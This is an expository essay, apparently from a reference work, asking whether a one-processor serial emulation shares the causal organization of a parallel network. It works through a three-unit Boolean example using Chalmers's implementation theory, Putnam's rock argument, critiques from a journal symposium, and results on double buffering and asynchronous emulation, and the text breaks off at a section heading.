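# Whether a Serial Emulation Reproduces the Causal Organization of a Parallel Network

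## Serial emulation, parallel networks and causal organization

A serial emulation is a computation in which a single processor reproduces the behaviour of many interacting parts by working through them one after another. A one-processor computer can simulate weather, traffic or nerve cells this way, although the real air masses, cars and cells all act at once. The difference matters in the philosophy of mind because many philosophers hold that a mind depends on how the parts of a system act on one another, whatever they are made of. Neurons act on one another at the same time and along their own connections. A computer that simulates them can pass through matching states, but its processor takes the neurons in turn, and one simulated neuron affects another only through that processor and its memory. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether such a computer has the causal organization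 of the brain or only produces a correct description of it.

### Two machines

Three units are enough to show the problem. A unit here is a small physical device with two states, on (1) and off (0). Wires bring it the present states of other units, and a fixed rule turns those states into its own next state. A clock, which is a circuit that gives out a regular pulse, keeps the units in step: at each pulse all three change together, each from what the others were just before. The rules are these:

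- A becomes (B OR C), so it comes on if at least one of B and C was on.
- B becomes (A AND C), so it comes on only if both A and C were on.
- C becomes (A XOR B), so it comes on if exactly one of A and B was on.

Three units with two states each have eight joint states. Writing the states in the order ABC, the rules give the following table.

| Present state (ABC) | Next A (B OR C) | Next B (A AND C) | Next C (A XOR B) | Next state (ABC) |
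|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 001 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |

If the network starts at 010, it goes through 101, 111 and 110, then alternates between 100 and 001. It stays at 000 if it starts there. The states 010 and 011 do not occur in the last column, so the network is in them only when someone puts it there. Each unit depends on both of the others and not on itself, which makes six connections.

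The other machine consists of a memory and a processor, and has no such connections. A memory cell is a circuit that holds a 0 or a 1 until something overwrites it, and each cell has a numbered address. The processor is a circuit that fetches instructions and values from memory, performs one simple operation at a time on the values in a few small internal stores (registers), and writes results back. Engineers call this arrangement a von Neumann architecture. Three of the cells stand for A, B and C. The processor reads the cells for B and C, computes their OR and stores the result as the new value of A. It then computes the new value of B from A and C, and the new value of C from A and B. It stores the new values separately from the old ones until it has computed all three. One complete pass through the units, called a sweep, matches one pulse of the parallel network. If the cells held 010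 before the sweep, they hold 101 after it.

The same registers thus carry out the computations of A, then B, then C. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, describes this as normal for present computers, in which one processor may handle the computations for many nodes of an artificial neural network. He contrasts this with hardware in which particular physical components have lasting, specific roles, as he thinks brain circuits largely do.

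If the parallel network is in state 001, B will be off after the next pulse. If someone first switches A on by hand, making the state 101, B will be on instead. Changing the contents of the cell for A in the same way before the sweep begins has the same effect in the serial machine. B's next state therefore depends on A in both machines. In the parallel network this dependence runs through a wire from A to B, whereas in the serial machine it runs through a processor that also carries every other dependence in the system.

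### Functionalism and the stakes

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's functional role makes it the state it is. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, explain this role as a pattern of causal relations: certain inputs cause the state, the state causes certain outputs, and it interacts with other internal states. They compare a mental state to a heart, which can be made of muscle, plastic or titanium so long as it pumps blood. Computational functionalism is the narrower thesis that the roles that matter are information-processing roles. A functionalist can reject this thesis, for instance by holding that the role of pain includes effects on hormones that data processing alone would not have.

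Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, treats a causal organization as a set of claims about how the states of parts depend on one another. The three-unit network has twelve basic claims, four for each unit. One of them is that if A and C are both on, B will be on after the next pulse. None of them refers to wires, voltages or silicon. On the most liberal reading, a system has the network's organization if its parts and their states can be labeled so that all twelve claims are true. Shiller thinks this reading is too liberal because it includes contrived systems that hardly anyone would credit with a mind.

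Some functionalists hold that fine-grained causal organization fixes experience. On this view, if the serial machine shares the parallel machine's organization, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain on an ordinary processor would have that brain's experiences despite the different hardware. If the organization differs, the simulation might have other experiences or none, and two computers running the same model could differ in experience because of their circuitry. Shiller warns that people could waste resources on systems that feel nothing, or cause suffering in systems that they wrongly take to feel nothing. Those who reject functionalism have less at stake, because they can grant that the organization is the same and still deny that the emulation has a mind.

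### Organizational invariance

Most of this debate draws on the account of causal organization that the philosopher David Chalmers gives in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), an essay he wrote in 1993. He calls this organization "causal topology", meaning the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the causal connections work. A system has such a pattern at several levels of detail. For minds, the relevant level is one fine enough to determine the causes of behaviour, which in the brain is probably the level of neurons or something coarser.

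A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the causal topology. Chalmers lists such changes, and the three-unit network can illustrate them. One can move the network to another room, or stretch it and lengthen its wires. One can replace unit B with a different device that also comes on exactly when A and C were both on; Chalmers's own example is replacing a neuron with a silicon chip. One can also replace the causal links, provided that the new links keep the same pattern of dependence, as when engineers replace a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. The list ends with any other change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction.

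Most properties can change while a system's causal topology stays the same. An aeroplane on the ground may have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it is no longer flying. If someone gradually replaces the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, at some point the system stops breaking down food. Chalmers maintains that most mental properties are different, and that systems with the same fine-grained causal topology will share them. He makes an exception for properties such as knowledge, which depend partly on the world outside the system. The thesis follows fairly directly for states such as belief and learning, which he takes to be defined by their causal roles. It does not follow as directly for conscious experience, so he relies there on a separate thought experiment about switching between neural and silicon circuits. He also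 limits the thesis to the actual laws of nature. He can conceive of a system that has the same organization but no experience, though he does not expect one to exist in the actual world.

The replacement of links bears most directly on serial emulation, in which a processor fetches and stores values in place of the six wires. If a route through memory counts as a link that keeps the same pattern of dependence, the emulation is another permitted replacement, stranger than the electrical telephone exchange but of the same sort. The list alone is not enough to settle whether it does, because the telephone engineer exchanges one link for another, whereas here a single device replaces all six links and the working parts of all three units. The general clause doesn't help either, because applying it requires already knowing whether the pattern has changed. Chalmers therefore needs a formal definition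 of when a physical system has a given organization, and he supplies one in his account of implementation.

His definition of causal topology also favours the emulation from the start, because it ignores how the connections work, which is the most obvious difference between the two machines. A critic can reply that the definition leaves out too much. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish these two positions. For computational functionalists, the relevant structure is the abstract causal organization of the information processing, which a program can have on many kinds of hardware. For intrinsic causal-structure functionalists, it is the physical interactions through which the hardware's components constrain one another. Both camps speak of causal structure and allow for minds made of something other than neurons, so their disagreement about serial machines can look factual when it is partly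 about which structure they mean.

### Three claims of sameness

When people say that an emulation "does the same thing" as the original, they may mean that it has the same input and output, the same sequence of states, or the same causal organization.

Systems that work differently inside can easily have the same input and output. Suppose the network starts in state 100 and the only visible output is a lamp showing the state of unit C. The lamp will be off, on, off, on, for as long as the clock runs. A single switch that flips at every pulse produces the same display, though it has no units A and B. The same applies to larger systems, and Chalmers avoids basing his argument on behaviour, partly because a giant lookup table might behave like a person and have no mind.

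Requiring the same sequence of states is a stricter standard, but how strict depends on whether the match must hold for one run or from every starting state. The better standard is that the two machines agree on all eight rows of the table, because a recording of the run that began at 010 would match that run but would not respond to interference. Two machines can still meet this standard with different wiring. Suppose a network has units P, Q and R, in which P has the value that A would have, Q has the value of B, and R is on whenever A and C would differ. At each step, P becomes (Q OR (P XOR R)), Q becomes (P AND NOT R), and R keeps its value if Q was off and takes the value of P if Q was on. Each of the eight states of ABC has exactly one partner among the states of PQR, and the partners follow one another in the same order from every starting point. Yet P and R each depend on their own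 previous state, which no unit in the original does.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives a similar example, comparing three small systems that have the same input-output behaviour and the same diagram of transitions between their global states, but different internal causal structures. Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness that assigns a system a number, Φ, for how far its causal powers over itself exceed those of its parts. Two of the three systems have Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64, in the theory's own units. Even if Φ does not measure consciousness, the example shows that a diagram of global states does not determine a system's causal structure.

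Shiller's 2023 paper describes a more extreme case, an imaginary computer he calls the Number Mapper. It stores the whole state of a brain as one very large number and looks up the next number in a table. Its states follow the same sequence as the brain's, but it has no separate part for any neuron.

The serial emulation is a much better copy than any of these. It has a separate cell for each unit, and each cell agrees with its unit after every sweep, from all eight starting states. A recording, PQR and the Number Mapper do not achieve that. So the emulation satisfies strong forms of the claims about output and states, provided one looks at it only between sweeps. The claim about causal organization is harder because it concerns how each state brings about the next, and in the serial machine that happens through a long series of operations with no counterpart in the parallel network.

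### The main positions

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar sets the weakest condition for a conscious mind, on which an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough, whatever internal structure supports it. Chalmers requires the right causal organization and holds that an appropriately designed computer simulation has it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a conditional version, on which a simulation also has the properties that matter for consciousness if it really has the relevant organization. On this view, a critic must say what structure is missing.

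On the other side, the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness* (2014) that experience requires causal power in the physical system itself, and that even a detailed digital simulation of a brain would lack that brain's experience. Shiller is less certain but suspects that stored values may be the wrong sort of thing to play the role of neurons, because they remain passive in memory until a processor changes them. In *The causal topography of cognition*, a reply to Chalmers, Harnad (2012) argues that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that computation suffices for consciousness and thinks that a conscious artefact might have to be much closer to a living system than conventional digital computers are.

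## What it takes to implement a combinatorial-state automaton

Chalmers starts from the idea that a physical system implements a computation when the causal structure of the system mirrors the formal structure of the computation. If the standard for mirroring is too low, every object runs every program, and a serial emulation trivially has the organization of the network it emulates. Chalmers reached his definition by adding conditions to weaker ones, and the emulation has to meet those conditions.

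### Putnam's rock

The weakest version concerns finite-state automata (FSAs). An FSA is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. An inputless FSA takes in nothing from outside. The three-unit network becomes an inputless FSA if one treats each of its eight joint states as a single label, ignoring that 101, for example, is made up of separate states of A, B and C.

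Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system implements every inputless finite-state automaton (FSA). An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Signals from outside keep changing the rock, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. For the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, we can call the range of states that the rock passes through in the first minute s1, the range for the second s2, and so on up to s7. If the network starts at 010, its first seven states are 010, 101, 111, 110, 100, 001 and 100. We can then pair s1 with 010, s2 with 101, and so on. Since 100 occurs twice, we pair it with the state "s5 or s7". Under this pairing, the rock goes through the network's states in the right order.

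Putnam's example is an automaton that only alternates between two states, but his method works for any inputless FSA. If the method is sound, a rock implements any inputless FSA that a functionalist considers sufficient for a mind.

One common objection is that "s5 or s7" is not a natural physical state. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that the computational states of an ordinary PC are also groupings of this kind, combining electrical signals in different components.

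### Strong conditionals

Chalmers objects that the pairing only records what the rock happened to do. Implementation requires that if the system were in a given state, however it got there, it would go into the right next state. He calls this kind of claim a strong conditional.

The rock fails to satisfy the strong conditionals in two ways. First, its transitions are unreliable, because slightly different surroundings at 12:03 could have pushed it into another state. Putnam offered a proof that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but the proof assumes the conditions at the rock's boundary during the next minute, which are part of what it ought to derive. Second, the pairing leaves out states that the run never reaches. A network that starts at 010 never enters 000 or 011, but it would still go from 011 to 101 if someone put it in 011. Nothing in the rock corresponds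 to that fact. Chalmers therefore requires a physical state for every formal state and a strong conditional for every line of the table. He says a videotape of someone's life could go through the same sequence of states as the person without being a cognitive system.

Putnam had considered an objection based on a different kind of counterfactual, that if the system had not been in one state, it would not have gone into the next. Such claims depend on which possible situations are most similar to the actual one, and he thought similarity was too vague a notion to rely on. Strong conditionals avoid this problem because, like laws of nature, they cover all or nearly all situations in which the system is in the given state. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has questioned whether conditionals about states that never occur could matter to experience, but Chalmers leaves that challenge for separate treatment.

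### A clock and a dial

Strong conditionals are easy to satisfy. Here, a clock is any part that reliably runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. A rock with a wristwatch and a three-position switch attached has both. The following table pairs the joint states of the clock and dial with those of the network.

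| Clock reading | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 | Dial at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010 | 011 | 000 |
| 2 | 101 | 101 | 000 |
| 3 | 111 | 111 | 000 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 000 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 000 |
| 6 | 001 | 001 | 000 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 000 |

After that, 100 and 001 keep alternating in the first two columns. The first column covers the run from 010, and the other two supply the states that this run misses. Every line of the network's table now holds as a strong conditional. For example, if the watch and the switch were in any state paired with 101, they would go into a state paired with 111. Chalmers lets the clock run forever so that every reading has a successor, and he proves in general that every system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless FSA.

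Chalmers concludes that inputless FSAs are the wrong kind of automaton for describing a mind. Their states form a few unbranching chains that may join and that end in loops, as in a wind-up toy. An FSA with inputs is better because its next state depends on both its present state and its input, so the chains can branch. But a weaker form of the problem returns. If a system has a dial and an input memory, which is a part that enters a different state for every possible history of inputs, as a tape recorder does, then it implements every FSA with the same input-output behavior. Chalmers imagines one machine that always outputs zero, and another that works out whether each input is prime and then outputs zero in either case. The first machine, with a recorder and a dial, implements the second. Likewise, two people who behave alike would implement the same FSAs if both carried a video camera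 and a dial, and a functionalist who relied on FSAs would have to call them mentally alike.

### States with parts

The trouble, in Chalmers's diagnosis, is that an FSA's internal states are labels without structure, whereas the state of a brain or a computer has parts that act on one another. His remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). The state of a CSA is a list of substates [S1, S2, …, Sn], and each element of the list can take a limited number of values. A rule for each element gives its next value from the previous list and the inputs, and similar rules give the outputs. A physical system implements a CSA if it meets these conditions:

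- Its internal states divide into substates [s1, s2, …, sn], each belonging to a distinct physical region of the system.
- A mapping takes these physical substates to the values of the corresponding elements of the CSA, and similar mappings cover inputs and outputs.
- For every transition ([I1, …, Ik], [S1, …, Sn]) → ([S′1, …, S′n], [O1, …, Om]) of the CSA, if the system is in a state and receives an input that map to the left-hand side, this reliably causes it to enter a state and produce an output that map to the right-hand side.

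As a CSA, the running example has the state [A, B, C], where each element is 0 or 1, and it has no inputs or outputs. Its rules are A′ = B OR C, B′ = A AND C and C′ = A XOR B, where ′ marks the next value. They generate eight transitions, such as [1,0,1] → [1,1,1]. The parallel network implements this CSA. Its three devices are the regions, the mapping takes "on" to 1 and "off" to 0, and the wiring makes all eight transitions reliable. The lack of inputs is not a problem here, because the interaction among the parts supplies the complexity that an inputless FSA lacks. Chalmers points out that even in the brain of a blind, deaf and paralysed person, if one neuron were in a different state, others would respond differently.

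Many rules are local, meaning that an element depends on only a few others. The rule for B, for example, involves A and C but not B itself. Chalmers adds that in such cases one can require a restricted conditional, on which the few relevant substates must themselves cause the result. A and C being on must cause B to come on, whatever state B was in. The network's twelve basic claims are all restricted conditionals.

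These twelve claims, taken as predictions, follow from the eight full transitions. For example, if 101 and 111 both lead to a state in which B is on, then B will be on next whenever A and C are on. The locality clause adds a claim about what causes each unit's next state. A device could read all three units, find their joint state in an eight-row table, and set each unit to the listed value. All eight transitions would hold, but the device would use B's own state in the lookup, so one could dispute whether A and C alone caused B to come on. Chalmers does not specify how direct the causation must be.

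A serial emulation does not clearly satisfy either clause. Each unit has its own memory cell, which suggests a distinct region, but the processor computes the next states of all three units in the same registers. The cells for A and C also have no effect on B until the processor reaches the instructions that read them.

### Why the regions must be distinct

Without the region clause, a CSA is only an FSA in another notation. Sprevak translates one into the other by encoding a state with substates A, B and C as the number 2^A × 3^B × 5^C. The state 101 becomes 10, the state 111 becomes 30, and the transition between them becomes 10 → 30. Since every whole number above 1 has a unique prime factorization, one can always recover the original list. Writing states as lists therefore does not by itself make an automaton harder to implement.

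Chalmers proves the same point by constructing false substates, which the watch and switch can illustrate. Let "B is on" mean that the watch and switch are in any state whose label has 1 as its middle digit. According to the table, these are the states in which the clock reads 1, 3 or 4 and the dial is at 1 or 2. Define "A is on" and "C is on" in the same way from the first and last digits. A and C are both on only when the clock reads 2 or 3 and the dial is at 1 or 2. One tick later the clock reads 3 or 4, so B is on, as the rule for B requires. The other rules also hold from every starting state. If these definitions were legitimate, a watch and a switch would implement the network's CSA, and a clock with enough readings and a dial with enough settings would implement a CSA for a whole brain.

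In a system made of one clock and one dial, "A", "B" and "C" are three ways of sorting the system's states. Finding out whether any of them is on requires checking both the clock and the dial. The region clause excludes this case by requiring the physical differences that determine the value of A to be in one place and those that determine the value of B to be in another. A system works by interaction among separate components only if it meets this requirement.

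Chalmers illustrates how demanding the full definition is with a CSA that has 1,000 elements, each with 10 possible values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so an implementation must satisfy at least that many transitions, each with at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states satisfies them all at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. By the same calculation, the chance for the three-unit network is one in 8⁸, or about one in 17 million.

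These odds are weaker evidence than they seem because they apply to a mapping chosen in advance. In the rock and watch constructions, the mapping is chosen afterwards, to fit. An inputless FSA with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states would have just as many constraints, yet a clock and a dial with enough positions would implement it. The large numbers make contrived implementations unlikely only if something limits the choice of mapping, and in Chalmers's account that is mainly the region clause.

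The region clause does not exclude every contrived case. Suppose three regions hold the records a, b and c, and at each step every region replaces its record with a copy of all three, so that [a, b, c] becomes [abc, abc, abc]. Each region then carries enough information for someone to map it to whatever value the CSA requires, even after states that the system never actually enters. But every record triples in length at each step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, so no physically realistic system could work this way for long. Chalmers would still like to exclude such systems in principle, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the exact condition open. He also suspects that the region clause may be too strict, since computers with virtual memory can move a value from one place to another.

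### The symposium on the CSA formalism

In 2011 and 2012 the *Journal of Cognitive Science* published Chalmers's essay with four submitted and eight invited responses, followed by his reply. Several contributors criticized the definition of implementation, and some of their objections bear on the difference between serial and parallel machines.

Sprevak argues that distinct regions are neither necessary nor sufficient. A machine could store several values in one place as signals of different frequencies. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, with each pulse identified by its timing. To show that distinct regions are not sufficient, he marks out adjacent regions in an arbitrary open system, one for each element of the CSA. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any FSA one chooses, and whatever happens at the borders can count as the regions'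 inputs and outputs to one another. Together the regions then go through the states of the CSA.

This construction works for an actual run. Sprevak says it is not hard to give the transitions the force of strong conditionals too, but he does not show how. The tripling records give reason to doubt him, because each region would have to respond correctly to every combination of states in the others, including combinations that never occur. Brown (2012) makes the related argument, in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations very like those that CSAs were meant to avoid. The three-unit network's CSA is finite and has no inputs, so if Brown is right, meeting the definition would tell us little about either the serial machine or the parallel one.

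The other dispute is about how much a CSA description leaves out. Chalmers first published the account in *On implementing a computation* (1994), where he held that it was general enough to cover all other discrete formalisms. One such formalism is the Turing machine, in which a head moves along a tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols. Its CSA description puts the state of the head and the state of every square in a single list. Sprevak accepts that the result computes the same function but denies that it works in the same way. The list no longer separates data on the tape from control in the head. A Turing machine whose head is on square 1 has to pass every square in between before it can read square 15,000, whereas an element of a CSA can depend directly on any other element. The two formalisms also differ in what counts as a basic operation and in what can happen at the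 same time. Further conditions could restore each of these features, but different architectures would need different and sometimes incompatible conditions.

Brown objects that CSAs can perform any computation in a single step, because nothing limits how complicated an element's rule may be. Brown adds that, without further restrictions, they can even "compute" uncomputable functions. The 1993 essay had mentioned the need for restrictions on infinite lists but did not work them out.

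All the elements of a CSA can change at every step, whereas a Turing machine rewrites one square at a time. The CSA formalism therefore suits the parallel network, where all the units update together. It suits a one-processor computer less well, because the computer has to be described as a very long list of cells and registers. The computer's serial operation appears only as a pattern in the rules, which leave nearly all of these values unchanged from one step to the next.

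Which automaton a serial emulation implements also depends on how much processing counts as one transition. If each operation of the processor is a transition, the machine implements a large automaton that looks nothing like the network's. The network's three rules could describe the machine only if a whole sweep counts as one transition. Chalmers remarks that translating a Turing machine involves a similar choice, whether writing a symbol and moving the head make one transition or two, but that the choice matters little there.

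Chalmers can accept both descriptions, since he holds that one system may implement many automata. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir argues that even theories designed to exclude universal implementation allow a single system to implement different complex automata at the same time. Chalmers had already considered a computer that runs two complex AI programs and might have two minds. He suggested ascribing mental properties to a system together with an automaton, not to the system alone.

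Miłkowski (2011) argues in *Beyond Formal Structure* that the underlying mistake is to treat machines as interchangeable once they compute the same function. A serial and a parallel automaton can compute the same function, so psychologists who want to know which of them underlies a human ability have to look at reaction times and the machinery itself. Miłkowski imagines a Turing machine with a head so worn that it tears the paper tape, which no one could predict from the machine's CSA. He also describes a Linux laptop that emulates an old Macintosh. The laptop's emulator can break down, a failure the Macintosh cannot have because it contains no emulator. He concludes that a theory of implementation must describe causal complexity, which he distinguishes from computational complexity, citing earlier work by Matthias Scheutz. He thinks replacing CSAs with a more flexible formalism, such as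 abstract state machines, would not be enough.

Chalmers can accept all of these differences. The laptop can implement the old Macintosh's automaton along with others of its own, and causal topology leaves out materials by design. Faults are harder to dismiss, because they can show which dependencies share a mechanism. In the parallel network, a defect in the circuit that computes B's next state disrupts only the rule for B, but in the serial machine a defective register can disrupt the rules for all three units. The CSA [A, B, C] has no element for that register, so its rules do not cover the fault.

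## How one processor steps through a network

A processor that uses the same registers for A, B and C has to take the units in some order, and a serial emulation produces the right states only if its program handles that order correctly. The processor keeps a counter that holds the number of the unit whose turn it is. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Fetch the values of the unit's inputs from memory.
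2. Compute the unit's next state from them.
3. Store the result.
4. Advance the counter, or return it to the start after the last unit.

A microstep is one operation of the serial machine within a sweep. A sweep can be divided more or less finely, and here each microstep is one pass through the cycle, which takes several instructions on a real processor. The counter and the registers make up the control state, which determines what the machine does next.

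### Overwriting the units in place

The simplest program computes each unit's new value and immediately stores it in that unit's cell. If A := X means "store X in A's cell", a sweep in the order A, B, C is A := B OR C, then B := A AND C, then C := A XOR B. These are the network's rules, but the processor uses A's new value to compute B, and the new values of both A and B to compute C.

Starting from 100, the program computes 0 OR 0 and switches A off. B stays off. It then computes 0 XOR 0 for C and gets 0, although the old value of A would have given 1. The machine is now at 000 and stays there, while the network alternates between 100 and 001. The following table compares a single sweep with a single pulse from every starting state.

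| Start (ABC) | Network | In-place program |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 100 | 110 |
| 010 | 101 | 101 |
| 011 | 101 | 110 |
| 100 | 001 | 000 |
| 101 | 111 | 110 |
| 110 | 100 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 | 110 |

The network and the program go to the same next state from 000, 010 and 111, but they keep agreeing only from 000. From 010, both go to 101, and then the network goes to 111 while the program goes to 110. After that, the program alternates between 101 and 110 forever.

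Changing the order in which the program updates the units does not help. If it overwrites A first, it turns 100 into 000. If it overwrites B first, it turns 010 into 000, and if it overwrites C first, it turns 001 into 000. In each case, the cells now hold what they would have held had the sweep begun at 000, so updating the other two units gives the same result as a sweep from 000. The network, however, goes from 100, 010 and 001 to three different states, none of them 000.

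### Double buffering

The serial emulation relies on the usual remedy, double buffering, which stores old and new values separately. The machine needs three more cells, A\*, B\* and C\*. It takes three microsteps to compute the new values from A, B and C and store them in the starred cells, then three more to copy them back.

The table shows one sweep from 100. The counter indicates which microstep comes next, and the starred cells start with their values from the previous sweep.

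| Microstep just completed | Counter | A | B | C | A\* | B\* | C\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start of sweep) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: A\* := B OR C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: B\* := A AND C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: C\* := A XOR B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4: A := A\* | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5: B := B\* | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6: C := C\* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

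The result is 001, as in the network. The next sweep takes the machine back to 100 and returns every cell and the counter to the values in the top row.

The cells for A, B and C match the units between sweeps, but during the copying they can hold a mix of old and new values. After microstep 4 they hold 000, a state the network never enters from 100. The network would stay at 000, but the machine goes on to 001 because the starred cells and the counter also affect its next state. With six two-state cells and six counter positions, the machine has 384 joint states, compared with the network's eight.

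The effect of interference also depends on its timing. Switching the cell for A before the sweep has the same effect as switching A in the network, but switching it between microsteps 2 and 3 affects only C, because it comes too late to affect B. Switching it after microstep 3 has no effect, because microstep 4 overwrites the change. Whether a machine with these intermediate states implements the network's automaton depends on what the definition of implementation requires of them.

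A common variant avoids the copying. Nehaniv (2003), in *Asynchronous Automata Networks Can Emulate Any Synchronous Automata Network*, describes it as the usual way to run cellular automata (regular arrays of identical units) on sequential computers. The program keeps two complete sets of cells. Each sweep reads from one set and writes to the other, and then the sets swap roles. A one-bit flag can record which set is current. If the first set holds 100, three microsteps fill the second with 001, and a fourth flips the flag.

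For a network of 1,000 units, this takes 1,001 microsteps per sweep instead of 2,000. It also removes the mixed states, since anyone reading the set that the flag marks as current sees 100 change to 001 in a single microstep. But the physical cell that stands for A changes with every sweep, which makes it harder to say which region belongs to which unit, as with the virtual memory that worried Chalmers.

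### The memory cost of taking turns

Double buffering stores every unit's state twice. In *On the cost of simulating a parallel Boolean automata network*, Bridoux, Guillon and colleagues (2017) asked how much of that extra memory is necessary. They compared two networks of two-state units, like those in the running example. One updates all its units together, and the other updates them in a given order, each once per sweep. The serial network may use different rules and have extra units.

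A processor that updates one unit at a time can need more memory cells than the network has units. For example, if two units exchange values at every step, updating either one erases the value the other needs. A third cell lets the program save one value before overwriting it. A network of n units never needs more than n extra cells, because the program can copy every value before updating any unit.

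To find the exact number of extra cells for a given network and order, Bridoux and colleagues draw a graph with one point for each of the network's states. They connect two states if the network takes them to different next states but they become identical partway through the sweep, when some units have their new values and the rest still have their old ones. The extra cells must then hold different values for the two states, or the program will give both the same next state. The problem is now to colour the points so that connected points never share a colour. Each colour stands for one setting of the extra cells, so one cell allows two colours, two cells allow four, and so on.

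In the running example, with the order A, B, C, the connected pairs are 000 and 100, 001 and 101, 010 and 110, 011 and 111, 001 and 011, and 101 and 111. Two colours are enough, one for states in which A and B are equal and the other for states in which they differ. A single extra cell, D, can therefore replace the three starred cells:

1. D := A XOR B
2. A := B OR C
3. B := (D XOR B) AND C
4. C := D

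From 101, for instance, D becomes 1, A stays 1, B becomes (1 XOR 0) AND 1, which is 1, and C becomes 1. The result is 111, which is correct. By the third microstep no cell holds the old value of A, so the program recovers it by combining D with B. The emulator that uses the least memory therefore has the right states after every sweep, but during the sweep it spreads one unit's value over two cells. Double buffering uses more memory but keeps each old value in one cell until the program has finished with it.

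Bridoux and colleagues prove that the worst combination of network and update order requires between n/2 and 2n/3 + 2 extra cells, and they conjecture that the true number is n/2. Bridoux (2018), in *Sequentialization and Procedural Complexity in Automata Networks*, lowers the upper limit to about n/2 + log₂(n/2 + 1) for two-state units. For 1,000 such units, this reduces the upper limit from 668 to 509, while the lower limit remains 500.

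Letting the program choose the update order can greatly reduce the number of extra memory cells it needs. Bridoux considers six units in three pairs, with the members of each pair exchanging values. The program needs three extra cells if it must update one member of every pair before any of their partners, but only one if it can finish each pair before starting the next. He also constructs networks that need at least n/3 extra cells in any order. Sparse wiring reduces the number needed. For units connected in a long chain, one extra cell is always enough, because a program that works along the chain never has to store much about the part it has already updated.

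These figures count cells and updates but leave out the computation each update requires. The proofs allow each update to be an arbitrarily complicated function of all the cells. Brown complained that the rules of a CSA can be similarly complicated. An engineer would usually choose double buffering anyway, because memory is cheap and the program can use the network's own rules unchanged.

A program can also use less memory by performing more updates. To exchange the values of cells a and b without a third cell, it can perform a := a XOR b, then b := a XOR b, then a := a XOR b. Bridoux excludes this method because it updates a twice. According to *On simulation in automata networks* (2020), Burckel proved that single-unit updates can reproduce any network without extra units, provided that the rules may differ from one update to the next. The program then depends more on its control state,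 which must specify both the unit and the rule for each update. If every unit must keep one rule throughout, and units have three or more states, there are networks that no serial network of the same size can reproduce.

### Emulation without a fixed order

All these programs depend on a fixed sequence of updates, but Nehaniv proves that a network can work without one. In his construction, each unit stores its current state, its previous state and a counter that cycles through 0, 1 and 2. Units may take turns in any order, even at random or several at a time, as long as each keeps getting turns.

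On its turn, a unit checks the counters of its neighbours, the units it is connected to. If any neighbour's counter is one count behind its own, the unit does nothing. Otherwise it advances its counter. If the counter was at 0 before advancing, the unit also computes a new state, using the current state of each neighbour whose counter is at 0 and the previous state of each neighbour whose counter is at 1.

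Suppose the three-unit network starts at 100 with all counters at 0, and the units take turns in the order A, A, C, B. On its first turn, A computes 0 OR 0, switches off, stores its old state 1, and moves its counter to 1. On its second turn, it does nothing, because B and C are behind. C then uses A's previous state, because A's counter is already at 1, computes 1 XOR 0, and switches on. The in-place program went wrong when C used A's new state instead. B uses the previous states of both A and C, computes 1 AND 0, and stays off. The current states are now 001.

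In this construction, different parts of a large network can be at different steps. Neighbours are never more than one step apart, but the largest possible gap between two units grows by about one step for every three connections separating them. In a row of five units, one end can complete its second update before the other end has made its first. The states the parallel network would have had at one pulse may therefore never all be present at once. An observer can still recover them by recording each unit's state when it reaches the corresponding step.

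Taking turns in this way takes more time and memory. Each unit needs three successful turns for every step of the original network, and many other turns accomplish nothing. In *Life Won't Wait!*, Hayes, Janes and Moore prove that under random updating this slowdown has limits that depend only on the largest number of connections any unit has. Nehaniv's method replaces a unit that has n states with one that has 3n², so a two-state unit needs 12. For cellular automata with standard grid neighbourhoods, *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata* (2025) reduces this to 4n. A unit with 100 states would then need 400 instead of 30,000.

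### When update order changes the outcome

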